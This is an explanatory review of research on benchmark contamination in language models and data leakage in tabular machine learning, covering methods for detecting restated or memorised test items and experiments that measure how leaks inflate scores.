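Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how common restated test questions are in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers at the Allen Institute for AI publish its training corpus. They call training on such semantic duplicates "soft contamination". They searched about 350 million passages, made up of a random 1 per cent of the pretraining text and all of the post-training data, which teach the model to follow instructions.

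Computing an embedding for every passage took two days on eight high-end processors. The full pretraining corpus would take roughly 200 days on the same processors, which would be feasible for a large developer. Deciding which of the close passages are duplicates is harder.

Spiesberger and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to compare test problems with training data. For each test problem, they took 100 passages from each of five training datasets, either the 100 most similar or a random 100 from the most similar 0.1 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash checked whether each passage posed the same task, posed a more general one, or supplied the insight needed to solve the test problem. A stronger version of Gemini then rechecked the pairs that Flash had accepted.

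They compared the judge with their own labels on 190 pairs. It accepted at least 96 per cent of the pairs they labelled exact or equivalent, and at most 5.5 per cent of those they labelled non-duplicates. It was weaker when the test problem was a special case of the training problem, missing 30.4 per cent of such pairs for CodeForces, a set of competitive-programming problems, and 16.5 per cent for MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

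One MBPP exercise asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its duplicate in the training data asks for the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers in a list. If each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, the two problems are the same, though they share almost no wording. The training item wrongly gives 11 as the sum of a list that adds up to 8, but its program is correct.

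In 63 per cent of the duplicate pairs from CodeForces and 43 per cent of those from MBPP, the two problems had different statements but the same algorithm. Only 15 and 2 per cent, respectively, were nearly word-for-word copies.

### How many test problems have a duplicate

Candidate pairs with a higher cosine similarity were more likely to be duplicates. Fewer than 1 per cent of pairs below 0.35 were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, but even above 0.8 it reached only 60 to 85 per cent.

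Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate among its 100 closest passages in each dataset, as did 75.9 per cent of the 468 CodeForces problems. The closest passage was a duplicate for about 90 per cent of MBPP problems but only 28.4 per cent of CodeForces problems. An audit based only on the nearest neighbour, as the label recovery rate is, would therefore have missed most of the affected CodeForces problems.

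Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, because the judge misses some duplicates and the search covered little of the pretraining text. But false alarms inflate the figures. With 500 candidates per problem, a judge that wrongly accepted one pair in 500 would give 63 per cent of problems at least one false duplicate. The second judge should have removed many false alarms, but the hand-labelled sample had only 23 unrelated CodeForces pairs, too few to rule out such a low error rate. The 28.4 per cent figure is more reliable, because it is based on far fewer candidates and true duplicates are much more common among the closest passages.

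The MBPP result also reflects the nature of MBPP as much as that of Olmo. MBPP's exercises include finding the volume of a sphere and picking the even numbers out of a list, and any large collection of code will contain programs that do these things. A model that learned to do them from ordinary code has learned some programming, and it seems odd to call that contamination. The term fits CodeForces better, because its problems are meant to require contestants to come up with an idea.

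### What standard filters remove

Spiesberger and colleagues ran published filters on the duplicate pairs they had confirmed. The table shows the share of pairs that each filter would have removed.

| Filter | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (any shared run of 50 characters) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3 (shared sequences of 13 words) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3 | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.78% | 0.04% |
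| All the filters tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

No single filter removed more than about 6.5 per cent of the pairs. The filters may catch a larger share of duplicates in unfiltered data, because Olmo's developers had already filtered theirs, which probably removed some of the easy matches before the search began. Of the nine model releases that Spiesberger and colleagues surveyed, only the one for Gemini 2.5 mentions a filter based on meaning, and it gives no details.

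A filter also has to check for the right benchmark. The data for Olmo's final training stage contained exact copies of at least 49.5 per cent of ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles on which Olmo's developers reported a score. They have since corrected the error.

### Fine-tuning on half a benchmark

To measure how duplicates affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half (the seen items), then tested it on the original questions from both halves. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote out the reasoning for each training answer.

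The benchmarks were ZebraLogic, MBPP and MuSR, whose murder mysteries ask which of two suspects is guilty. The semantic duplicates of MuSR questions in the table tell a new story with the same underlying logic. Those of ZebraLogic reword the puzzle, and those of MBPP solve the same exercise with a different program. Each benchmark had a control, a related benchmark on which the model did not train. MuSR's control was TrueDetective, a harder set of mysteries. ZebraLogic's was the science questions of ARC-Challenge, and MBPP's was HumanEval, another set of Python exercises.

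| Benchmark | Fine-tuned on | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | nothing | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR | exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR | semantic duplicates | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| MuSR | similar items, not duplicates | – | 68.6% | 25.1% |
| ZebraLogic | nothing | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic | exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic | semantic duplicates | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
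| ZebraLogic | similar items, not duplicates | – | 22.9% | – |
| MBPP | nothing | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP | exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP | semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| MBPP | similar items, not duplicates | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both the leaked and the clean halves of the test, so the model was not copying answers to particular questions. The usual way of measuring inflation, which compares leaked items with clean ones, fails here because training on the leaked items also raised the score on the clean ones. With exact copies of half the test in the training data, this method gives an inflation of 0.5 × (87.9 − 87.3), or 0.3 points, although the score had risen by more than 21.

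On MBPP, by contrast, exact copies helped mainly on the seen items, while semantic duplicates raised scores on both the seen and unseen halves by 7 to 9 points. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because Olmo's training data already contained copies of about half the benchmark.

Some of Olmo's gain on MuSR probably comes from learning how Claude, a better model, reasons through mysteries. Claude scores 91.6 per cent on the benchmark, and in another run a weaker teacher, GPT-4.1 mini, produced gains 4 to 5 points smaller.

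### Similar items that are not duplicates

Fine-tuning on the training passages with the most similar embeddings, when these were not duplicates, produced no clear gain on any of the three benchmarks and lowered accuracy on ZebraLogic by 14 points. Most of the passages closest to ZebraLogic's puzzles were much easier puzzles of the same type, so the model may have learned habits from them that fail on hard ones.

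This is a problem for any leak rate based only on a similarity threshold. An embedding can place two texts close together because they share a topic and format, but a model gains only if one text helps it answer the question in the other. A threshold can therefore count harmless passages as leaks. It can also miss real leaks, because many of the CodeForces duplicates have different problem statements. A person or a model therefore has to read the text pairs. Photographs and scans are less prone to false matches, because two nearly identical pictures almost always show the same thing.

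The control is weaker than it looks, however. The closest passages to MuSR's mysteries had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4, so for that benchmark the experiment did not test very similar passages. Spiesberger and colleagues also describe the teacher's reasoning only for the duplicates. If the similar passages came without it, the two conditions differed both in how closely the passages matched the test questions and in whether they included reasoning.

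### Ten points at a natural rate

The experiments above used far more duplicates than a real training set is likely to contain. To estimate a realistic proportion, Spiesberger and colleagues noted that about 40 per cent of the passages sampled from the 0.1 per cent of training data most similar to MBPP were duplicates. That gives 0.4 × 0.001, or 4 duplicates in 10,000 training items, for each test problem.

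They then fine-tuned three models on 10,000 ordinary instruction examples, replacing 500 of them with four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. A second run used four exact copies of each mystery instead, and a third used no duplicates. The table gives accuracy on the other 125 mysteries after ten passes through the data.

| Model | No duplicates | Exact copies | Semantic duplicates | Gain from semantic duplicates |
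|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0% | 51.2% | 62.4% | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 65.6% | 68.9% | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3% | 75.0% | 74.7% | 11.4 points |

All three gains are statistically significant. Olmo, though, showed no gain after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse.

The rate is also less natural than its name suggests, because it comes from MBPP, whose exercises are commonplace. The search found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo's data. For CodeForces, the search confirmed 1,150 pairs, about 0.5 per cent of candidates rather than 40 per cent, so the same calculation would give a far lower dose. Because all 125 mysteries had duplicates at once, 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data came from a single benchmark. The experiment shows that a few restatements per question can raise scores on questions that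 have none, but it does not show how much restatements have raised scores on real benchmarks.

### Is the generalisation shallow?

Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain "shallow generalisation" if it extends to other items in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The evidence that the gains don't extend to related benchmarks is weak. Olmo scores 28 per cent on TrueDetective, where guessing would score about 24, so the test may be too hard for the model to show any improvement. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, and there is little reason to expect training on logic puzzles to help with those.

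HumanEval is the best-matched control because it tests the same skill as MBPP and the model scores well above zero on it. Semantic duplicates raised HumanEval accuracy from 55.3 to 67.0 per cent. This may be the most informative of the three comparisons, and it suggests that the learning transfers. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that their controls are imperfect and that an unchanged score on them is only weak evidence against transfer. They recommend that developers report results on a related benchmark where the model scores well above chance.

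Another objection is that these gains are not inflation, because a higher score on questions outside the training set is normally a success. The gain is a problem only if readers take a MuSR score as a measure of general reasoning, which they usually do. Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a similar argument, that developers may reasonably try to cover every common task in training instead of relying on models to generalise. They reply that developers who do this should say so.

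Recall of specific answers can also survive rewording. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, wrote 2,048 small programming tasks whose correct answer depended on an arbitrary code that a model could not work out. Two versions of each model trained on the codes for opposite halves of the tasks, so only one version had trained on the code for any given task. Training on the code raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points across two models and two programming languages, and by 3.2 to 10.3 points on paraphrased tasks. Because the codes were arbitrary, this gain can only be recall. However, the training data repeated each code 64 times, which is more exposure than most test questions get.

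### Asking a closed model to recite the test

Spiesberger and colleagues' search is possible only when developers publish the training data, and few do. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) uses a method that needs only the model. The researchers gave a base model, one that has only learned to continue text, a few solved examples and a test question. They let it keep writing after it had answered and checked whether it produced other questions from the same test. They counted a question as leaked only if the output contained its full text, answer options and reference answer, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing.

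One study tested four base models on 20 benchmarks. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3 per cent of HumanEval, 85.4 per cent of OpenBookQA (school science) and 80.1 per cent of GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). In one HumanEval exercise it repeated the misspelling "examble". DeepSeek's and Tencent's models reproduced 9.1 and 6.7 per cent of HumanEval respectively, and none of OpenBookQA. Such matches are very hard to explain unless the model trained on the test, except on WinoGrande, where questions come in near-identical pairs and a model that sees one can write the other.

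The researchers then recalculated each model's score with every leaked question marked wrong, which they call an Anti-Hack score. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6 per cent, moving it from first to last among the four models. This adjustment is severe because it assumes the model would have failed every question it could recite. Dividing the Anti-Hack score by the share of questions that did not leak gives the model's accuracy on those questions, which can be compared with the original score to estimate the inflation.

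| Benchmark | Leak rate | Reported score | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on other questions | Inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | 97.3% | 1.3 |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 86.5% | about 4.7 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 34.6% | 59.2% | 32.8% | 50.2% | 9.0 |

By this estimate, ERNIE would still do well on GSM8K and OpenBookQA without the leak, but it would lose its lead on GPQA, where the other three models scored 47.5 to 50.9 per cent. The estimate could be too low, because the remaining questions may also have been in the training data. A model does not always reproduce a question it has trained on, and the researchers warn that finding no matches does not show the data are clean. The probe also cannot detect semantic duplicates, since a model that learned a restated problem would not be expected to reproduce the test's wording.

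### Kernel divergence

Choi, Khanov and colleagues (2025), in *How Contaminated Is Your Benchmark?*, proposed a score based on how much a model changes when it trains on the benchmark. If the questions are new, fine-tuning should shift their embeddings more than if the model has already seen them. Let dᵢⱼ be the distance between the model's embeddings of questions i and j before fine-tuning, and d′ᵢⱼ the distance afterwards. In its simplest form, the kernel divergence score is

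S = −(1/E) × Σᵢⱼ exp(−dᵢⱼ²) × |d′ᵢⱼ² − dᵢⱼ²|

where E is the square root of the sum of exp(−dᵢⱼ²) over all pairs. The exponential gives more weight to questions that started close together. A pair whose squared distance moves from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 0.61 × 0.4, or 0.24, to the sum, while one that moves to 0.52 adds only 0.012. The minus sign makes a higher score mean more contamination.

Choi and colleagues tested the score on mixtures of seen and unseen texts in known proportions. Its rank correlation with the true proportion averaged 0.990 across three collections, compared with 0.966 for a much simpler measure of how well the model predicts the text. When the seen and unseen texts came from the same sources, which is a fairer test, the average was 0.944.

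They then ranked 11 real benchmarks for 13 models. MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, had the highest average contamination rank, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, had the lowest. But the order from most to least contaminated runs almost exactly from the smallest benchmark (500 questions) to the largest (10,042), with one swap between sets of 544 and 500. A larger benchmark means more fine-tuning steps and more pairs in the sum, and both could lower the score. The controlled tests kept the size of each mixture fixed, so they would not have revealed this effect. The ranking is therefore poor evidence about which benchmarks leaked.

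The published scores also run from 0 to 1 within each model, so one benchmark would rank as "most contaminated" even for a model that had seen none of them. Choi and colleagues warn against comparing scores between models. They did not test the method on restated questions, and it requires access to the model's weights.

### When only the answers are available

Users of most commercial language models can't see the models' weights or token probabilities. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect training data from a model's output text alone. The method checks whether a model predicts the next token of a text correctly, first without extra context and then after reading similar texts from the same dataset. The extra context tends to improve predictions on new text and worsen them on memorised text. On 11 open models with known training data, the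 method separated datasets the models had seen from ones they had not with an average AUC of 0.952. The unseen datasets were newer than the models, though, so some of that success may reflect unfamiliar subject matter. Lau and colleagues describe their results on commercial models as mainly exploratory.

Other statistical tests have done poorly outside the laboratory. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, applied three of them to 25 models in 335 cases and got the right answer in 201. One method marked both the training and the test portions of several text collections as training data, although the models had trained on only one portion of each. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that published training data remain the most reliable basis for claims about contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues caution, however, that treating Olmo's contamination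 as unusual would punish its developers for openness, when the closed models may be just as contaminated.

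## Controlled experiments on tabular data

Leakage is easiest to study in controlled experiments on tabular data, because simple models train on a small table in seconds. A researcher can train each model twice, once properly and once with a leak added by hand, and score both versions on the same test rows so that the test is equally difficult for each. Evertz and colleagues used this design on vulnerable code, but with only one model and three datasets. With tables, researchers can use thousands of datasets and compare how much different kinds of model copy from their training data.

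### Four kinds of leakage in 2,047 datasets

In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Simon Roth ran 29 experiments on up to 2,047 public tables with two classes each. The median table had 1,901 rows and 18 input columns. In the main experiments, he split each table into five folds and used the same folds and random seed for the proper and leaky versions.

The effect is the change in AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half. If a model scores two ill patients 0.9 and 0.4 and two healthy people 0.5 and 0.1, it ranks the ill patient higher in three of the four ill-healthy pairs, so its AUC is 0.75, or 75 points.

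| Kind of leakage | Example | Average gain in AUC (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation | Rescaling columns with averages that include test rows | under 0.5 |
| Selection | Choosing the best of ten models by their test scores | 0.8 to 4.5 |
| Memorization | Copying test rows into the training data | 0.1 to 7.3 |
| Boundary | Shuffling rows that have a real order in time | 2.3 on 14 tables |

Estimation leakage, the kind textbooks warn about most, had almost no effect here. Memorization produced the largest single gains, but Roth ranks selection as the bigger practical problem because it inflated scores on about nine tables in ten, while memorization only happens when the data contain copies.

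The "proper" scores may also contain some leakage. *TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) examined 100 tables from popular benchmarks and found leaks in 11, caused by preparation errors, near-duplicate rows or unsuitable splits. If a table already contains natural copies, they raise the scores of both of Roth's versions, so the difference between the scores reflects only the added leak. Roth accepts that his estimates are conservative for reasons like this.

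### Copied rows and six kinds of model

To measure memorization, Roth copied 5, 10 or 30 per cent of the test rows, with their labels, into the training data. He ranked six kinds of model by d_z, the average gain from the copied rows divided by the standard deviation of that gain across tables. A model can therefore have a high d_z because its gain is large or because its gain varies little between tables.

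| Model | How it predicts | d_z, 5% copied | d_z, 10% copied | d_z, 30% copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Combines separate evidence from each column | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression | Weighted sum of the columns | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| XGBoost | Many shallow trees, each correcting the earlier ones | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Random forest | Average of many deep trees | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
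| Nearest neighbours | Vote among the closest rows | 0.92 | 1.01 | 1.25 |
| Decision tree | One tree, grown until it fits every training row | 0.87 | 1.11 | 1.38 |

Roth tested naive Bayes and XGBoost on 989 tables, about half as many as for the other models, so the ranks of these two are less certain.

The more flexible models had raw gains of 1.3 to 2.6 points when 10 per cent of the test rows were copied. The tree's lead over logistic regression grew from 1.1 points with 5 per cent copied to 6.4 points with 30 per cent copied, so the study's largest gain, 7.3 points, was almost certainly the tree's at 30 per cent.

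A simple calculation reproduces these figures. A fully grown tree scores every row 0 or 1, and its AUC then equals the average of its accuracies on the two classes. If the tree gets every copied row right, its gain reaches the ceiling on inflation given earlier, where L is the leak rate:

L × (100 − clean AUC)

A gain of 7.3 points at L = 0.3 implies a clean AUC of about 76. The formula then predicts gains of 1.2 points at L = 0.05 and 2.4 points at L = 0.1. These are close to what Roth found, so the tree behaves almost exactly like a lookup table on copied rows.

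### Do the rankings agree?

Ankit Sharma's *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* is a much smaller benchmark, with 600 paired comparisons across eight datasets, five kinds of leak, three models and five random splits. For the duplicate leak, Sharma copied 20 per cent of the test rows into the training data, which raised AUC by an average of 1.52 points (95 per cent interval 0.40 to 2.80).

The two studies found similar effects for the different kinds of leak. In Sharma's benchmark, rescaling with test rows changed AUC by −0.01 points and filling in missing values by −0.11. Encoding each category by its average label, including test labels, added 2.42 points, compared with 2.1 in Roth's study. Choosing columns using test labels added 1.93 points, but only after Sharma had added at least 150 columns of random noise to each table. Roth found that the same leak added 0.1 points on ordinary tables and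 1.8 on tables with more than one column for every ten rows.

The AUC gains Sharma reports from duplicates vary a great deal between datasets, mostly because a higher clean AUC leaves less room for improvement. AUC is the percentage of positive–negative pairs ranked correctly, and a copied row can help to rank any pair it belongs to. With 20 per cent of rows copied, about 1 − 0.8², or 36 per cent, of pairs contain at least one copied row, so the gain can be at most about 0.36 × (100 − clean AUC).

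| Dataset | Clean AUC | Largest possible gain | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 150 columns | 73.5 | 9.54 | 4.82 |
| Extramarital affairs survey | 70.3 | 10.69 | 3.57 |
| Synthetic, 250 rows | 84.9 | 5.44 | 2.57 |
| 1996 US election survey | 95.7 | 1.55 | 0.76 |
| Breast cancer | 98.5 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Handwritten digits | 98.3 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Wine | 99.7 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Iris | 99.1 | 0.32 | −0.02 |

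On six of the eight datasets, the three models together gained between a third and a half of the maximum.

The order of the models differs between the studies. In Sharma's benchmark, duplicates added 2.55 points for the random forest, 1.35 for a vote among five nearest neighbours and 0.65 for logistic regression. Roth ranked nearest neighbours above the forest. The two rankings may be compatible, because Roth ranked models by d_z and Sharma by the size of the gain. A model that gains two points on average with a standard deviation of three has a lower d_z (0.67) than a model that gains one point on average with a standard deviation of one (1.0). Sharma's order also depends heavily on the few datasets where the scores had room to rise.

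### Synthetic rows in a heart-disease survey

Leaks in published work are harder to measure because correcting them often also changes the test set. In *Comment on Iacobescu et al. Evaluating Binary Classifiers for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction*, Eltawil, Byham-Gray and colleagues (2026) re-examined a 2024 study that reported 99 per cent accuracy for a classifier using the two nearest neighbours.

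Only about 8 per cent of the people in the survey had heart disease, so the original researchers balanced the classes with SMOTE-ENN. SMOTE creates an artificial row partway between a real row of the rare class and one of its neighbours in that class. ENN then deletes rows whose labels disagree with those of their neighbours. Together these steps increased the data from 306,939 to 472,485 rows. The researchers did this before splitting the data, so an artificial row could end up in the training set while the real row it was made from was in the test set.

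| Model | Published accuracy | Rebuilt, resampled before the split | Rebuilt, resampled after the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 99% | 92% | 77% |
| Random forest | 94% | 95% | 84% |
| Gradient boosting | 95% | 95% | 87% |
| Logistic regression | 88% | 85% | 68% |

Eltawil and colleagues attribute the 15-point drop for nearest neighbours to leakage. But logistic regression, which can barely exploit single rows, fell by 17 points. The change in the test set better explains much of the drop. Resampling before the split balanced the test set and removed many of the hardest rows. Splitting first left a test set of real people, 92 per cent of them healthy, so a model that always predicted "healthy" would score 92 per cent and beat all four models. The 99 per cent was certainly misleading, but this comparison can't show how much of it came from copying.

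In Roth's experiments on 777 tables with unequal classes, applying SMOTE before the split caused about as much leakage as repeating rows (d_z = 0.55 and 0.56, respectively). The artificial rows evidently resemble the originals closely enough to cause leakage, even though they are not exact copies.

### The antioxidant content of foods

Ozkat (2026), in *Leakage-Aware Machine Learning and Deep Learning Benchmarking of Food Antioxidant Capacity Prediction*, studied duplicates that occur naturally. The dataset has 3,135 foods, and the models predict the logarithm of each food's measured antioxidant content from its description and category. Of these foods, 39.4 per cent share a name with another. Foods with the same name are usually different brands or batches, and their measurements can differ widely. For example, nine entries for dried oregano range from 21.4 to 96.6 millimoles per 100 grams.

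Ozkat compared a random split, in which 36.5 per cent of test foods had a namesake in training, with a grouped split that kept each name on one side. The score is R-squared:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the average of the true values. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average.

The simplest "model" is not trained. It returns the average content of training-set foods with the same name, or the median of the food's category if there are none.

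| Model | R², grouped split | R², random split | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category median | 0.442 | 0.464 | 0.022 |
| Name lookup | 0.442 | 0.553 | 0.111 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.610 | 0.663 | 0.053 |
| Random forest | 0.573 | 0.621 | 0.048 |
| BiLSTM (a neural network reading letter by letter) | 0.608 | 0.656 | 0.047 |
| XGBoost | 0.610 | 0.629 | 0.018 |
| Ridge regression | 0.674 | 0.687 | 0.013 |
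| Neural network on word counts | 0.657 | 0.656 | −0.001 |

Under the random split, nearest neighbours beat the category median by 0.199, and the name lookup beat it by 0.089. Ozkat concludes that the name lookup accounts for 45 per cent of the nearest-neighbour model's advantage.

Under the grouped split, where no names match, nearest neighbours still beat the category median by 0.168. Separating the names therefore removed only 0.031 of the 0.199 advantage, or about 16 per cent. Lookup can reproduce 45 per cent of the advantage, but the model can recover most of it in other ways, such as by matching one kind of dried herb to another.

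The inflation figures are also noisy. The nearest-neighbour scores varied by 0.058 and 0.071 between the five repeats of each split, so an inflation of 0.053 is only a little larger than its standard error. The test foods differ between the two splits too, although Ozkat found that their antioxidant values had similar distributions. The larger gain from name lookup is much more certain.

Inflation depends on a model's settings as well as its type. When Ozkat tuned the forest, allowing each branch to choose from 3,000 text features, its grouped score rose from 0.573 to 0.656 and its inflation fell from 0.048 to 0.022.

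The study also confirms that ordinary label shuffling is a weak test for this kind of leak. When Ozkat shuffled the training values and retrained the models, all the scores fell to chance, even under the random split, where more than a third of the test foods shared a name with a training food.

### Whole test tables in the training data

Tabular language models are trained on tables written out as text, with phrases such as "The age is 41". *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026) examines one of these models, Tabula-8B, which was trained on T4, a collection of about four million tables from the web and GitHub.

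They searched T4 for tables on which the model had done unusually well. One was used to predict whether a married American woman was in the labour force. All 753 of its rows were in T4, labels included, and the model's accuracy was 99.6 per cent. The two copies had slightly different column names, and the labels were "1" and "0" in one and "yes" and "no" in the other. Hashing whole rows would therefore have missed the match.

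The contamination is certain, but it may not explain the score, because a model could classify nearly every woman correctly from two of the input columns, her hours of work and her wage. In the printed examples, a woman with 1,640 hours is in the labour force and one with no hours and no wage is not.

The same problem affects the stock-price tables, which made up half of the ten best results. Gorla and Puduppully found test rows in T4 that included the closing price the model was asked to predict, but the model's input also included an "adjusted" closing price, which is usually almost identical.

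Their comparison with models that had never trained on tables is more informative. For this control, they fine-tuned the same base model, Llama 3, on general instructions, with some extra examples of the answer format. Scores measure how far accuracy exceeds that of always giving the most common answer. On 14 tables unrelated to finance, Tabula-8B scored 6.5 points and the control 6.7. On 12 financial tables, Tabula-8B scored 66.1 and the control 48.2. Training on tables helped only on the financial tables, whose data is widely copied on the web. This fits memorization, though Tabula-8B may also have become better at reading prices.

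Contamination mattered less for the benchmark's other tasks. Leaving out five suspect tables reduced Tabula-8B's average lead over the control from 4.9 to 4.1 points.

Other models trained on real tables show no clear benefit from having seen a table in training. Tabular foundation models predict a new table's missing values from example rows given as input, without further training. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Know Physics?* (Tenachi, Hezaveh and colleagues, 2026) compared how one such model, TabDPT, ranked against other models on 28 tables from its training data and on 37 similar tables from outside it. TabDPT's advantage on the familiar tables was no larger than that of models that had seen neither group. The test could not have detected a benefit smaller than about one place in the ranking. For a second model, Real-TabPFN-2.5, the comparison used only one table of each kind.

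*FlexTab* (2026) describes a model that did relatively worse on TabArena, a benchmark with many tables in the model's training data, than on another with only two. But TabArena's tables are mostly numerical, and the model is weakest on numerical tables anyway.

*TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports that the training tables for Real-TabPFN-2.5 were filtered by name, column headings and hashes of rows and columns, and that their descriptions were then checked by hand. Column hashes would probably have caught the labour table, because its age column appears to hold the same numbers in the same order in both copies.

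### Why some models copy more than others

The results make sense if one asks how much weight a single training label carries when the model predicts an identical row. For linear regression there is an exact answer. Adding a copy of a test row, with its true label y, changes the prediction for that row from ŷ to

ŷ + [h / (1 + h)] × (y − ŷ)

where h, the row's leverage, is usually close to the number of columns divided by the number of training rows. With 18 columns and 1,900 rows, h is about 0.009, so the copy corrects less than 1 per cent of the error.

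| Model | Weight of the copied label |
|---|---|
| Single nearest neighbour, or fully grown tree | 1 |
| Forest of fully grown trees | about 0.63 |
| Two nearest neighbours | 0.5 |
| Five nearest neighbours | 0.2 |
| Linear regression, 18 columns and 1,900 rows | about 0.01 |

The forest's figure arises because each tree trains on a random sample of rows drawn with replacement, which includes any given row about 63 per cent of the time. Trees trained on the copy return its label, and the others predict it from other rows. Among five nearest neighbours, the copy has one vote and changes the outcome only if the vote was already close. The copy's weight in each model matches the order of gains in Sharma's benchmark, where the forest gained most, then five nearest neighbours, then logistic regression.

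The same reasoning explains why XGBoost gains less than a forest. Its trees are shallow and each makes only a small correction, so no single row has much influence. The reasoning also suggests that small tables are especially vulnerable to leakage. With 18 columns and 50 rows, a copied label would correct more than a quarter of a linear model's error. In Roth's experiments, oversampling before the split added 24.7 points of AUC on tables cut down to 50 rows, but 6.9 points at 2,000 rows.

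It is less clear how much neural networks gain from leakage. Roth expected unregularised ones to gain at least as much as forests but did not test any. In Ozkat's study, the network that processed text letter by letter gained about as much as the forest, while the one that used word counts gained nothing.

Some neural networks look up similar training rows when they make a prediction. Rubachev and colleagues tested two, TabR and ModernNCA, which had beaten strong tree-based models on older benchmarks. On eight industrial tables split by date, they ranked worse on average (6.0 and 5.6) than a plain neural network (5.0) and XGBoost (2.9). When the same kind of data was split at random, TabR beat the plain network on two tables and XGBoost on a third. Part of TabR's success on older benchmarks may therefore have come from training rows close in time to the test rows. Rubachev and colleagues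 also suggest that the many noisy columns in industrial tables make it harder to find useful neighbours, but their experiments don't separate the two explanations.
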